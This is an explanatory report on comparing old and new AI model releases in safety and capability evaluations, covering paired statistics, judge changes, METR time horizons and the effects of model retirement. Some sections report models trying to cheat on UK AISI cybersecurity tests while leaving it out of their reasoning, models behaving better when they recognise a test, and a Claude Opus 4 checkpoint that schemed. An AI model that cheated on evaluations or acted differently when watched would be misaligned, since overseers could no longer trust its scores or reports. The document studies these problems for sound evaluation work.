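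A full restart gives the successor its own complete result under its own key. Inspect can help keep the other settings the same. UK AISI's *Tasks* explains that the command `inspect log export-config` writes an earlier run's configuration to a file, which the user can then run with a different model. Some settings may not carry over. For example, GPT-6 Sol can run with reasoning turned off, but GPT-6 Astra cannot. If the successor rejects a setting, the report should name the setting and its replacement.

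A request to a retired model does not always produce an error. According to Inspect's changelog, DeepSeek has retired the names `deepseek-v4-flash` and `deepseek-v4-flash-vision-exp`, and requests to either now go to the newer V4.1 Flash. Google rerouted Gemini 3.7 Flash in a similar way in October 2026. A harness that does not check the served-model string would continue through such a change and report a complete run. If the team discovers the change afterwards, it can divide the answers by their served-model strings, or by the time of each request if the provider has published the exact time of the switch. If the team has neither the strings nor the switch time, it should discard the combined score.

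## Comparing an old release with a new one

When a provider replaces a model, users want to know whether the new one is safer. Suppose a team tested the old release last year and found 10 per cent of its answers unsafe. It now tests only the new release and finds 6.4 per cent. The drop may come from the model or from changes to the test, since the team may have updated its harness, removed faulty prompts, switched to another judge or raised the limit on answer length. If another team published the old score, several of these test conditions almost certainly differ.

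Write *S*(*m*, *q*) for the score of model *m* on instrument *q*, where the instrument is everything on the researcher's side: the harness, prompts, judge, settings and analysis code. If *q*₁ is last year's instrument and *q*₂ is today's, the apparent change splits into two parts:

*S*(new, *q*₂) − *S*(old, *q*₁) = [*S*(new, *q*₂) − *S*(old, *q*₂)] + [*S*(old, *q*₂) − *S*(old, *q*₁)]

The gap between the old model's original score and the new model's score combines the difference between the models with any change in the old model's score since it was first tested. That change comes from the new instrument, run-to-run variation and any drift in how the provider serves the old model. The team can separate the two parts only by running the old model again on today's instrument. Suppose the old model originally scored 10 per cent and the new model scores 6.4 per cent, a fall of 3.6 points. If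 the old model now scores 7 per cent, 3 of those points have nothing to do with the new release.

Researchers should run both models in the same period with the same instrument, and rerun the old model whenever the instrument changes. The harness should send each prompt to both models before moving to the next, so that an outage or a busy hour affects both. It should store their answers separately.

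Identical settings are not always possible or desirable. Some models reject a setting that others accept. METR tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks and then chooses a suitable scaffold, because an agent that handles its tools badly will look less capable than it is. A difference between two releases then reflects both the model and its scaffold. A researcher who wants to know what new training changed should match the settings as closely as possible, while a company about to switch models should test each one as it would deploy it.

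### METR's re-estimated time horizons

METR measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR revised the test in January 2026 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. It also moved from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives seven of them, in minutes.

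| Model | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

On the new version, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 1.5 times that of GPT-5, but dividing the new figure for Opus 4.5 by the old one for GPT-5 gives 2.3. The revision also changed the estimated pace of progress, because the estimated horizons of older models mostly fell and those of newer models mostly rose. For models released since 2023, the horizon's estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days, although the two estimates use slightly different sets of models.

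METR attributes most of the shifts to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It could check how much the harness contributed because it ran three models on both task sets in both harnesses. The figures are again in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
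| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Moving o3 to Inspect lowered its horizon by 17 per cent on the old tasks and raised it by 3 per cent on the new ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly changed on either set. No single conversion factor could have turned the old scores into new ones, so METR had to rerun the models.

METR has no new estimate for 19 of the 33 models it had estimated before. Some were no longer available, some would have needed large changes to the scaffold, and others had been far behind the leading models of their day. METR had tested two models, GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview, on the new tasks in Vivaria before their provider withdrew them. It kept the old estimates for the years before 2023, so its trend line from 2019 onwards combines estimates from two different test setups.

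The analysis code is part of the instrument too. METR fits a curve to each model's results, in which the probability of success on a task that takes a human time *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

where *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until March 2026 the code also penalised large values of β, which made the curves too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that this mistake tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and changed earlier ones less.

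METR could make this correction from stored results without rerunning any models. According to the update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, corrected the mistake on 3 March and added GPT-5.4 on 10 April. Someone who copied the Opus 4.6 figure in February and compared it with the April figure for GPT-5.4 would have been using two versions of the analysis without knowing it.

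A model's estimated horizon can also fall when the model improves. As a test, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the failures on short tasks made the best-fitting curve steeper. A new release that stopped making careless mistakes on easy tasks could therefore score lower than its predecessor, even with the same tasks, harness and code. METR also warns on its results page that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because the suite has too few tasks of that length, so the test can no longer reliably rank the strongest models.

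### A paired comparison on 500 prompts

When both models have answered the same prompts, the analysis should compare their answers prompt by prompt. In a hypothetical example, a team sends each of 500 harmful prompts once to an old release and once to its successor, and the same judge labels all the answers.

| | New model unsafe | New model safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model unsafe** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
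| **Old model safe** | 12 | 438 | 450 |
| **Total** | 32 | 468 | 500 |

The old model gave unsafe answers to 50 prompts, or 10 per cent, and the new one to 32, or 6.4 per cent. The 20 prompts on which both failed add equally to the two rates, so the fall depends only on the prompts where the models differ:

(30 − 12) / 500 = 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points

To find the uncertainty, give each prompt a difference *d*, which is 1 if only the old model was unsafe, −1 if only the new one was, and 0 otherwise. The average of *d* is 0.036. Its square, *d*², is 1 for the 42 prompts where the models differ and 0 for the rest, so the variance of *d* is 42/500 − 0.036², or 0.0827. The standard error of the average is then

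√(0.0827 / 500) = 0.0129, or about 1.3 points

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.1 to 6.1 points.

Without the prompt-level results, the team would have to treat the two rates as coming from separate sets of prompts. The standard error would be

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 500 + 0.064 × 0.936 / 500) = 0.0173, or about 1.7 points

and the interval would run from 0.2 to 7.0 points. The unpaired figure is larger because it includes variation in how hard the prompts are. A prompt that defeats one model is more likely to defeat the other, and pairing removes this shared part. To match the precision of the paired comparison, an unpaired one would need about 900 prompts for each model.

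McNemar's test is a quick check that uses only the 42 prompts where the releases differ. If the releases were equally safe, each of these prompts would be equally likely to count against either one. A split at least as uneven as the observed 30 to 12 would then occur 0.8 per cent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. If the team wrote 50 requests and reworded each one ten times, it should average the differences within each group of ten and treat the 50 averages as the data. If it ran several epochs, it should average each prompt's results before taking the difference.

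The 12 prompts on which only the new model failed are worth examining separately. If they all concern poisons, the new model may be worse for some users despite its better average. But each model answered each prompt only once, so some of the 12 failures will be due to chance and would not recur in a second run.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) examines how much performance on individual questions can change when average accuracy rises only slightly. Cacioli asked two pairs of small downloadable models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points. By Cacioli's measure, performance reliably improved on 11.0 per cent of questions and reliably worsened on 10.3 per cent. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with performance better on 15.3 per cent of questions and worse on 12.7 per cent. The losses were concentrated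 in physics for Llama and in law for Qwen.

Cacioli's threshold is too lenient for questions of medium difficulty. For the Llama pair, a question counts as changed if the number of correct answers out of ten rises or falls by two or more. If a model gets a question right half the time, a shift that large would occur by chance in about half of all comparisons. Many of the changes are too large for chance to explain, however. The median shift among the changed Qwen questions was nine answers out of ten.

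Cacioli also checked what a single run at temperature 0 would have found for the Llama pair. It missed 179 of the 425 questions that the repeated runs classed as changed, and 83 of the 329 changes it found were not reliable by the same measure. The lenient threshold probably inflates the number of missed changes. The study covers exam questions and small models, so the percentages may not apply to large models' refusals. A safety team can still use the same method by running each prompt several times.

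### Attempted cheating by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Published results often give only totals, which allow only an unpaired calculation. The UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) charts how often five models tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks, but does not state the rates in the text. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives 67 of 475 runs for GPT-5.4, or 14.1 per cent, and 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* confirms that each model had 475 runs, so the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol corresponds to 60 runs.

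The newer model tried to cheat in seven fewer runs, a fall of 1.5 percentage points. The unpaired standard error is

√(0.141 × 0.859 / 475 + 0.126 × 0.874 / 475) = 0.022, or 2.2 points

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in cheating rate from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol runs from a fall of 5.8 percentage points to a rise of 2.9. If the two models cheated equally often, a gap at least as large as the observed one would turn up about half the time. The counts are not good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol cheats less, but they do not show that the rates are equal.

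A larger gap in the same results is harder to attribute to chance. Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat in 7.8 per cent of runs, 6.3 points below GPT-5.4, and the standard error of that difference is 2.0 points. The p-value is about 0.02 after correction for the ten possible pairs among five models. But these calculations treat every run as independent. If the institute gave each model several attempts at the same task, the true uncertainty of both comparisons could be greater.

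Task-level results could also change the conclusion about the two OpenAI models. Suppose the 475 runs covered 475 different tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated only on tasks where GPT-5.4 also did. The models would then differ on seven tasks, and GPT-5.4 would be the only one to cheat on them. If the models were equally likely to cheat, the chance of a split that one-sided would be 1.6 per cent. This pattern is unlikely, but the totals don't rule it out.

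The measurement was not quite the same for both models because AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. AISI tested its cheating monitor on examples that people had identified to estimate how often it misses cases, but a modest difference in the miss rate between the two models would be enough to eliminate the gap. If the monitor caught 90 per cent of the attempts by GPT-5.4 and 80 per cent of those by GPT-5.6 Sol, the true numbers would be about 74 and 75.

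### Four models and their successors

In the second study of the start-up audit, Facchini paired each of the four models from September 2025 with the successor its provider offered a year later. All eight models received the same prompts, and the main measure was again the extra money they gave to founders from elite universities.

| Old model and successor | Time between tests | Elite gap | Cohen's *d* |
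|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | Same day | €12,966 to €24,987 | 0.37 to 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | One year | €32,141 to €21,051 | 0.42 to 0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro | One year | €31,421 to €75,055 | 0.24 to 0.77 |
| Mistral Large 2411, Mistral Large 2512 | One year | €24,084 to €19,691 | 0.23 to 0.51 |

In all four pairs, the successor differs from the original in a joint test of the nine effects of gender, origin and university (p = 0.005 for Google and below 0.001 for the others). It is less clear that the change of model caused the difference. Facchini could test both models on the same day only for the OpenAI pair, because the other three originals had become unavailable by September 2026. For those three pairs, other things also changed in the year between measurements. Comparing GPT-4.1 with itself a year later also gave p = 0.005, so a result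 like Google's can arise even when the model identifier stays the same.

The two OpenAI models were tested on the same day, which rules out slow drift as the cause of a difference between them but not an unusual day for one model. On 14 September 2026, the elite gap was €12,021 larger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-4.1, a difference that is not significant after correction for the study's 36 tests (p = 0.60). Facchini ran both models again in October. Adding the reported changes to the September figures gives gaps of about €12,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol and €13,700 for GPT-4.1, so the earlier difference had disappeared. A team should therefore repeat the whole comparison at least once.

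Only DeepSeek's change in the elite effect remains statistically significant after correction for 36 tests. DeepSeek V3.1 funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded €30,435 more than other funded founders. DeepSeek V4 Pro funded elite founders 33 points more often, but gave those it funded only €9,403 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts given to funded founders would have concluded that the bias had shrunk by about two-thirds, when it had mostly moved into the decision whether to invest.

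A new model may refuse fewer dangerous requests outright but leave the key steps out of its answers. Its lower refusal rate would then suggest that it is less safe than the old model, even though its answers might be no more dangerous. The team should read a sample of both models' answers before deciding that the refusal rate is still a good measure of safety.

The Mistral pair shows a problem with standardised measures. Its elite gap fell by €4,393, which could be due to chance, but Cohen's *d* more than doubled because the standard deviation of the amounts fell from €106,000 to €39,000. For OpenAI, the gap in euros nearly doubled in September while *d* fell slightly. Facchini reports both measures, since a reader who saw only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion about either pair.

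### Keeping or replacing the judge

Judge models are also superseded and retired, so a team that tests new models for a year or more will eventually have to decide whether to replace its judge. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) kept the same judge, `claude-sonnet-4-6`, to study whether a long coding session changes how a model talks about itself. They add an unrelated question, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", to the text of a real session and ask a model to answer it. The judge rates the reply from 0 (the model claims personal tastes without reservation) to 3 (it answers as a typical assistant). They repeat the question after meaningless filler text of the same length and subtract the real-session score from the filler score. A positive gap means the session moved the model away from its usual manner.

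| Model | Date of test | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29 July 2026 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 July 2026 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 July 2026 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29 July 2026 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16 September 2026 | 1.20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16 September 2026 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16 September 2026 | 0.01 |

The same judge scored both waves, so a change of judge cannot explain why the gap grew from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 or nearly vanished from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. The judge's identifier names a snapshot, so its weights should have been the same in both waves. Because the gap is the difference between two scores, a judge that marks every answer half a point too low leaves it unchanged, unless scores are cut off at the end of the scale.

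A consistent judge can still be wrong. When judges from five model families rated answers by Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap ranged from −0.12 with a GPT judge to 0.17 with the usual judge, so they disagreed about whether the sessions had any such effect on that model. All five still ranked Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. The order of the models is therefore better established than the size of any one gap. The gap for Fable 5.1 is as small as Sonnet 5's, so another judge might have reversed its sign. The changes from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra are much larger than the spread between judges, but the paper's five-judge comparison covers only the July models.

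Ding and colleagues did not retest any July model in September. Retesting one would have shown whether the rest of the instrument had stayed the same. They also ran Qwen3-32B in August, but with a different judge, so its gap of 0.47 is not comparable to the 0.49 for GPT-5.5.

A small sample can make judges seem to disagree more than they do. In an early check on Haiku 4.5, with five questions under each condition, the gap was 0.80 with the usual judge and −0.20 with GPT-5. With 125 answers under each condition, the gaps were 0.90 and 0.82. Part of the original disagreement arose because GPT-5's output limit had cut off some of its verdicts.

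A team sometimes has good reason to replace its judge. The provider may be about to retire it, or a newer judge may agree better with human readers. New releases can also produce kinds of answer that confuse an old judge, such as a polite offer of help that leaves out everything dangerous. The team should then have both judges score the stored answers of both releases, which requires no new calls to the tested models. In this invented example, the team from the 500-prompt comparison does so:

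| | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 10.0% unsafe | 6.4% unsafe |
| New judge | 14.0% unsafe | 10.0% unsafe |

The new release is safer according to both judges' scores, by 3.6 points on one and 4.0 on the other. If the team had kept the old judge's score for the old release and used the new judge only for the new one, it would have compared 10 per cent with 10 per cent and reported no change. If the two judges' scores had ranked the releases differently, the team would need people to label a sample of answers from each release, without knowing which model wrote them.

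### Newer models and familiar tests

Even when the whole test setup stays the same, a test may not measure the same thing in a newer model. One reason is that the newer model's training data may have included public test items. The old release, trained earlier, would not have had the same advantage.

METR checked for this by estimating horizons from its private tasks alone. Most 50 per cent horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10 per cent, but the one for Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40 per cent, from about 12 hours to 7. A handful of public tasks on AI research caused the drop, including one on which Opus 4.6 always succeeded and Claude Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR notes that Opus 4.6 does unusually well on this type of work in general. METR thinks the most likely explanation is that a few tasks strongly influence the estimate.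 A team can make the same check if it keeps some items private.

A newer model may also be better at recognising a test, since more capable models tend to notice more signs of one, such as an implausible company name, a convenient opportunity to misbehave or a file system containing only the task. If a model behaves more carefully when it notices these signs, its score will improve even if it treats real users the same way as before.

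The size of this effect depends on how often each model recognises the test. Let *u* be a model's rate of unsafe answers when it takes a request to be real, *v* its rate when it recognises a test, and *w* the share of prompts it recognises. The measured rate is

(1 − *w*)*u* + *wv*

Suppose that for both releases *u* is 10 per cent and *v* is 2 per cent, but the old release recognises 10 per cent of the prompts and the new one 60 per cent. The measured rates are then 9.2 and 5.2 per cent, a fall of 4 percentage points, although both models would give unsafe answers to real users equally often. The fall could well be statistically significant in a paired analysis of 500 prompts, and more prompts would make it look more certain. The bias can also raise the measured rate, since a model that concludes it is in a simulation may attack a system that it would otherwise leave alone.

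Estimating *w* is difficult. A researcher can ask the model afterwards whether it thought the situation was real, or search its reasoning for remarks about being tested. AISI's experience with cheating suggests that neither method is reliable. Models did not consistently acknowledge attempts to cheat when asked, and the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol gave no sign of them in 40 per cent of cases, as The Decoder reports. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87 per cent of its cheating actions, because it decides when to reason at length. Models that recognise a test may fail to mention it just as often. When releases are compared, a newer model may also write down less of its reasoning, which would make it look less aware than it is.

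A more informative approach is to vary how artificial the test looks and see whether the difference between the releases changes. Ding and colleagues ran this kind of check on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their questions normally begin with a sentence asking the model to set its coding task aside, which could suggest to the model that it is being tested. The gap between real sessions and filler was 1.18 points without the sentence and about 1.1 with it, so the wording did not create the effect in that model.

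A team comparing two releases would run both models on the original prompts and on prompts adapted from real conversations. If the new model's advantage is 4 points on the original prompts and 1 point on the adapted ones, much of the apparent improvement probably depends on the artificial setting. If the advantage is the same on both, test awareness is a less likely explanation, although the new model may have recognised the adapted prompts as tests too.

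## What can be repeated after a model is retired

Researchers can compare an old release with a new one only while the old one is still running, and providers often shut a model down within two years of releasing it. After that, readers can still check parts of a published study. How much depends on what the original team kept and whether anyone outside the provider can run the weights.

### Four kinds of repetition

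People who talk about repeating an experiment may mean any of four things.

| Kind of repetition | What it needs | What it can uncover | After retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing the statistics | A stored score for every sample | Mistakes and arbitrary choices in the analysis | Possible |
| Rescoring the outputs | Stored answers and a scorer | Wrong labels | Possible, but the original judge may be gone too |
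| Resampling the same model | The same weights, served in much the same way | Results due to chance, and answers to new questions | Impossible unless somebody still runs the weights |
| Testing a successor | The prompts, settings and scorer | Whether the finding holds for newer models | Possible |

Facchini's audit of start-up funding has lost most of its original models. Of the four models in the September 2025 wave, DeepSeek V3.1 left the standard service of its host, Together AI, on 14 May 2026. Mistral Large 2411 followed on 31 May and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June. GPT-4.1 is due to shut down on 14 January 2027.

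Facchini deposited the raw records and the analysis code, so anyone can recompute the statistics for all four models. Recomputing them can expose arithmetic errors and also show how the results depend on the choice of measure. For example, if the measure covers every founder, the elite advantage has three exceptions among the 36 combinations of model and pitch, all from GPT-5.6 Sol. If it covers only the founders that a model funded, there are still three exceptions, but one comes from DeepSeek V4 Pro.

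The choice of analysis can also change the main result. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, asked eight models to list the rules and conditions in a set of prompts, several times each, and calculated the share of model-prompt pairs for which every run gave the same list. Some pairs appeared in more than one round of testing. Using the round with the larger time budget for those pairs gave a share of 27.6 per cent, while using the earliest round gave 20.5 per cent. Both rules are defensible, and Sarkar could compare them without sending new requests to the models.

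A retired model's answers can be rescored only if someone saved them. Facchini did, so an independent recoding could check the rule used to recover badly formatted answers, and the two agreed every time. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 162 of the badly formatted answers, and leaving them out would have changed its elite effect by at most 0.007 standard deviations. Anyone can repeat these checks for as long as the files exist. But each answer is a single line with a decision and an amount, so nobody can use it to find out why the model preferred one founder.

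A judge model used for scoring can also be retired. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 17 February 2027 as the earliest retirement date for `claude-sonnet-4-6`, the judge that Ding and colleagues used. After it is retired, a reader who doubts the scores will have to use another judge or read the answers personally.

Retiring a model usually makes resampling impossible. Facchini found that GPT-4.1's pattern of bias changed over a year. A run in September 2027 could have shown whether it kept changing, but that run won't be possible. A third run is still possible for Claude Fable 5.1, whose elite effect jumped within five weeks, because Anthropic expects to keep the model until at least September 2027.

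Stored answers cannot replace resampling when a researcher has a new question. A commenter on the forum post *AI model history is being lost* points out that many theoretical arguments about misalignment predict differences between models. A researcher with a new test for such a prediction has to run it on old models as well as new ones.

An early version of Sarkar's study described models from DeepSeek and the Chinese company Zhipu as inaccessible. Sarkar later noticed that the client program timed out after 60 seconds, which may have cut off models that reason at length before answering. The host had retired the models by then, so Sarkar could not rerun the test with a longer limit and withdrew the claim.

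Researchers can still test a retired model's successor, but this does not verify the original model's results. The successors in Facchini's audit also favoured elite founders, which supports the general finding but does not show whether the euro figures for the original models were right.

### Retirement schedules and notice periods

On 11 December 2026, OpenAI shuts down `gpt-5-2025-08-07` and `o3-2025-04-16`, about 16 and 20 months, respectively, after the dates in their names. It announced both shutdowns on 11 June, which meets its stated minimum of six months' notice for generally available models. It gave only three months' notice, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini and two GPT-4o snapshots. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no reason given for GPT-4.1.

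These dates also mean that nobody will be able to extend Ristea and Mavroudis's survey of configuration codes a year after it began. The survey covered six OpenAI model names in the spring of 2026. *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum that reproduces a company email, gives 23 October as the shutdown date for `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`. The other five names point to models that close in January. The email listed the alias `gpt-4-turbo` but not the snapshot behind it, and a forum user asked whether the snapshot would close too.

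Facchini compared what companies promise with what they do. The table combines those findings with the dates on Anthropic's page.

| Company | Stated minimum notice | Notice in practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months | Three months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | Six months | Three months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Google | None for stable models | Three and a half months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Anthropic | 60 days | 61 days for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
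| Together AI | Two to three weeks | Only a removal date on record for DeepSeek V3.1 |

The comparison is part of an analysis of 43 passages from the public documentation, policies and terms of these companies and their services. Facchini found no contract that guarantees a stable model or an announcement before a change. Every contract reserves the company's right to change or discontinue the service. Google's terms allow it to discontinue any API at any time without liability, and Mistral promises reasonable notice but does not specify how many days. One person coded the passages with help from a language model, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed. Private contracts with large customers may contain better terms.

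An earlier version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice before a model was retired and a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year after launch. The current version promises 60 days' notice and describes its retirement dates as tentative.

Even 60 days' notice is enough for the original team to collect more data. Facchini's October run of Claude Fable 5.1 made 5,400 requests in 66 minutes. Before the model is retired, the team should run extra epochs and retest it with their current harness and judge, as a baseline for later releases. The notice doesn't help someone who first reads the paper a year later.

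Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, used a language model to extract the names of the models in 74,029 papers on language processing. They found 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6 per cent of these had used at least one version that its provider had deprecated, and 34.3 per cent had used at least one that had been shut down. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they used had been shut down. Only 14 per cent of the model mentions gave an exact snapshot, so many of the deprecation and shutdown dates are based on a family name such as "GPT-4". The share of papers with a shut-down model has probably risen since, because 6,513 of them used GPT-4, and OpenAI scheduled `gpt-4-0613` to shut down in October.

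Slow publication adds to the problem. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) collected 8,931 mentions of models from biomedical abstracts. For 42 per cent of these, the model had been retired by publication or had a retirement date within the following two years. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after Anthropic had retired it.

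### Fine-tuned models and hosted harnesses

Some safety experiments fine-tune a hosted model on a small dataset to see whether its behaviour gets worse. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the model they came from, but researchers lose the ability to repeat the training even earlier. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model on OpenAI's self-serve platform have been unable to start since 7 May 2026, and existing customers lose the option on 6 January 2027. A team new to the platform could therefore have prompted GPT-4.1 throughout the autumn of 2026 but not repeated a fine-tuning experiment on it.

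Evaluation harnesses can also be retired. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that its hosted evaluation service, which included a dashboard, a programming interface and automatic graders, would close on 30 November. It made the service read-only in the meantime and recommended Promptfoo, a separate program. Also on 30 November, it planned to withdraw reusable prompt objects, which let developers store a prompt on OpenAI's servers and refer to it by an identifier.

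For a careless team, losing the dashboard is worse than losing the model. A team whose only copies of the scores and answers were in the dashboard had to export them before the closing date to be able to recompute results and rescore answers later. If a paper gives only the identifier of a stored prompt, readers don't have the text they need to test a successor model.

### The withdrawal of Codex

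Researchers first faced this problem on a large scale in March 2023, when OpenAI announced on a Monday that it would stop supporting Codex, its code-writing model, that Thursday. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, and described this as an undercount. OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 instead, but a different result from that model would not have shown that the original paper was wrong.

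The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* reported that, after complaints, OpenAI promised to keep Codex available to researchers. Researchers had to fill in a form, and OpenAI decided who qualified. AI Snake Oil objected that the criteria were unclear and that access would last only "for a limited period of time", with no end date.

OpenAI kept at least one Codex model running past its announced shutdown date. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a fifteen-minute fault in that model on 2 June, ten weeks after that date. The entry does not show how many researchers had access or when that access ended.

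Notice periods have since lengthened from three days to several months. OpenAI also maintained dated snapshots for only three months in 2023, according to AI Snake Oil, whereas GPT-4.1 will have lasted 21 months. Retiring models still conflicts with repeating research on them. In *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history*, Johnson and Obradovich (2024) accept that developers have a reasonable interest in restricting outdated models, but want retirement methods that allow research on them to continue. Sarkar recounts that after OpenAI withdrew `text-davinci-003`, others could inspect the data and code from Johnson and Obradovich's own published study but could not submit its prompts again.

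### Preserved weights and access on request

Researchers can resample a closed model after its retirement only if somebody has kept its weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic commits to preserving the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists.

Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights keeps resampling possible in principle, but it gives outside researchers no right to use the models. On its current page, Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access when a model retires, and says only that it hopes to make past models public again at some point. The commitment mentions weights but not safety classifiers or serving software. If Anthropic reopened Claude Fable 5 in 2030 with that year's classifiers, the model's refusal rate could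 differ from the one a team measured in 2026. The commitment also seems to exclude training checkpoints that Anthropic neither released nor used widely, possibly including the early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 that schemed in Apollo's tests.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it in its app for paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Researchers can also request API access, which Anthropic intends to grant liberally. The API is better for safety experiments because the app adds its own instructions. Anthropic does not commit to keeping other retired models available in the same way.

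The main obstacle is cost, which according to Anthropic rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. A possible compromise is to restart old models occasionally. One reader of *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* expected this to cost nearly as much as running the models continuously. Another thought most of the cost comes from serving millions of users, so a monthly restart would be cheap unless the old software proved hard to install. Neither gave figures. For research, one week a year would probably be enough, since most experiments need only a few thousand requests.

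OpenAI says that in some cases developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by arranging dedicated capacity, meaning computers reserved for them. They have to ask the sales department, and OpenAI's page gives no price or conditions. This could help a company that needs more time to switch, but it is a poor basis for science because every reader who wanted to check a result would need a similar arrangement.

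Hosts may also retire the same model at different times. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud's Claude service set their own retirement dates, so a Claude model that has left Anthropic's interface may still be available there, though served differently.

Keeping old models available carries a safety risk. If a study shows that a model gives usable instructions for making poisons, retiring the model is a simple way to stop people from getting those instructions. Preserved weights can also be stolen. But if a company deletes the weights, nobody can check the finding or learn what caused it. The added danger from keeping a retired model is probably small in most cases, because stronger models are on sale. It is larger for a model with unusually weak safeguards.

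Giving vetted researchers access on request for a limited period seems the best compromise for such models. Its weakness, which critics also saw in the Codex programme, is that a company decides who may test claims about its own product. The commenter on *AI model history is being lost* doubts that any leading developer would release old models under an open licence, and suggests a central charitable foundation instead. Such an independent archive could vet applicants itself, but developers would first have to trust it with their model weights.

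### Downloadable models as reference points

A researcher who can download a model's weights avoids most of these difficulties. Dong and colleagues note that a copy on the researcher's own computers cannot be "deprecated, geo-blocked, or remotely altered". The researcher can also keep the serving software and settings.

Researchers may still be able to run an open model after a host drops it. Sarkar used open models through a commercial host in May and June 2026, and by 17 August the host had withdrawn four of the eight in the main ranking. Sarkar concludes that nobody can re-examine them. Nobody can do so through that host, but one of the four, Gemma 3 12B, can be downloaded. Its weights take about 24 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, which fits on one large graphics processor. Size can still be a barrier. DeepSeek V3.1 has 671 billion parameters, so even at one byte each, its weights would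 not fit on eight 80-gigabyte processors.

A study of a closed model can include a downloadable one as a reference point. Suppose a hosted model gives unsafe answers to 10 per cent of a team's prompts and a downloadable model to 7 per cent. Two years later the hosted model has been retired, and another team runs the same test on its successor and on the downloadable model. If the downloadable model again scores about 7 per cent, the second team has probably rebuilt the test correctly, and there is some reason to trust its score for the successor. If the downloadable model now scores 12 per cent, something in the test has changed.

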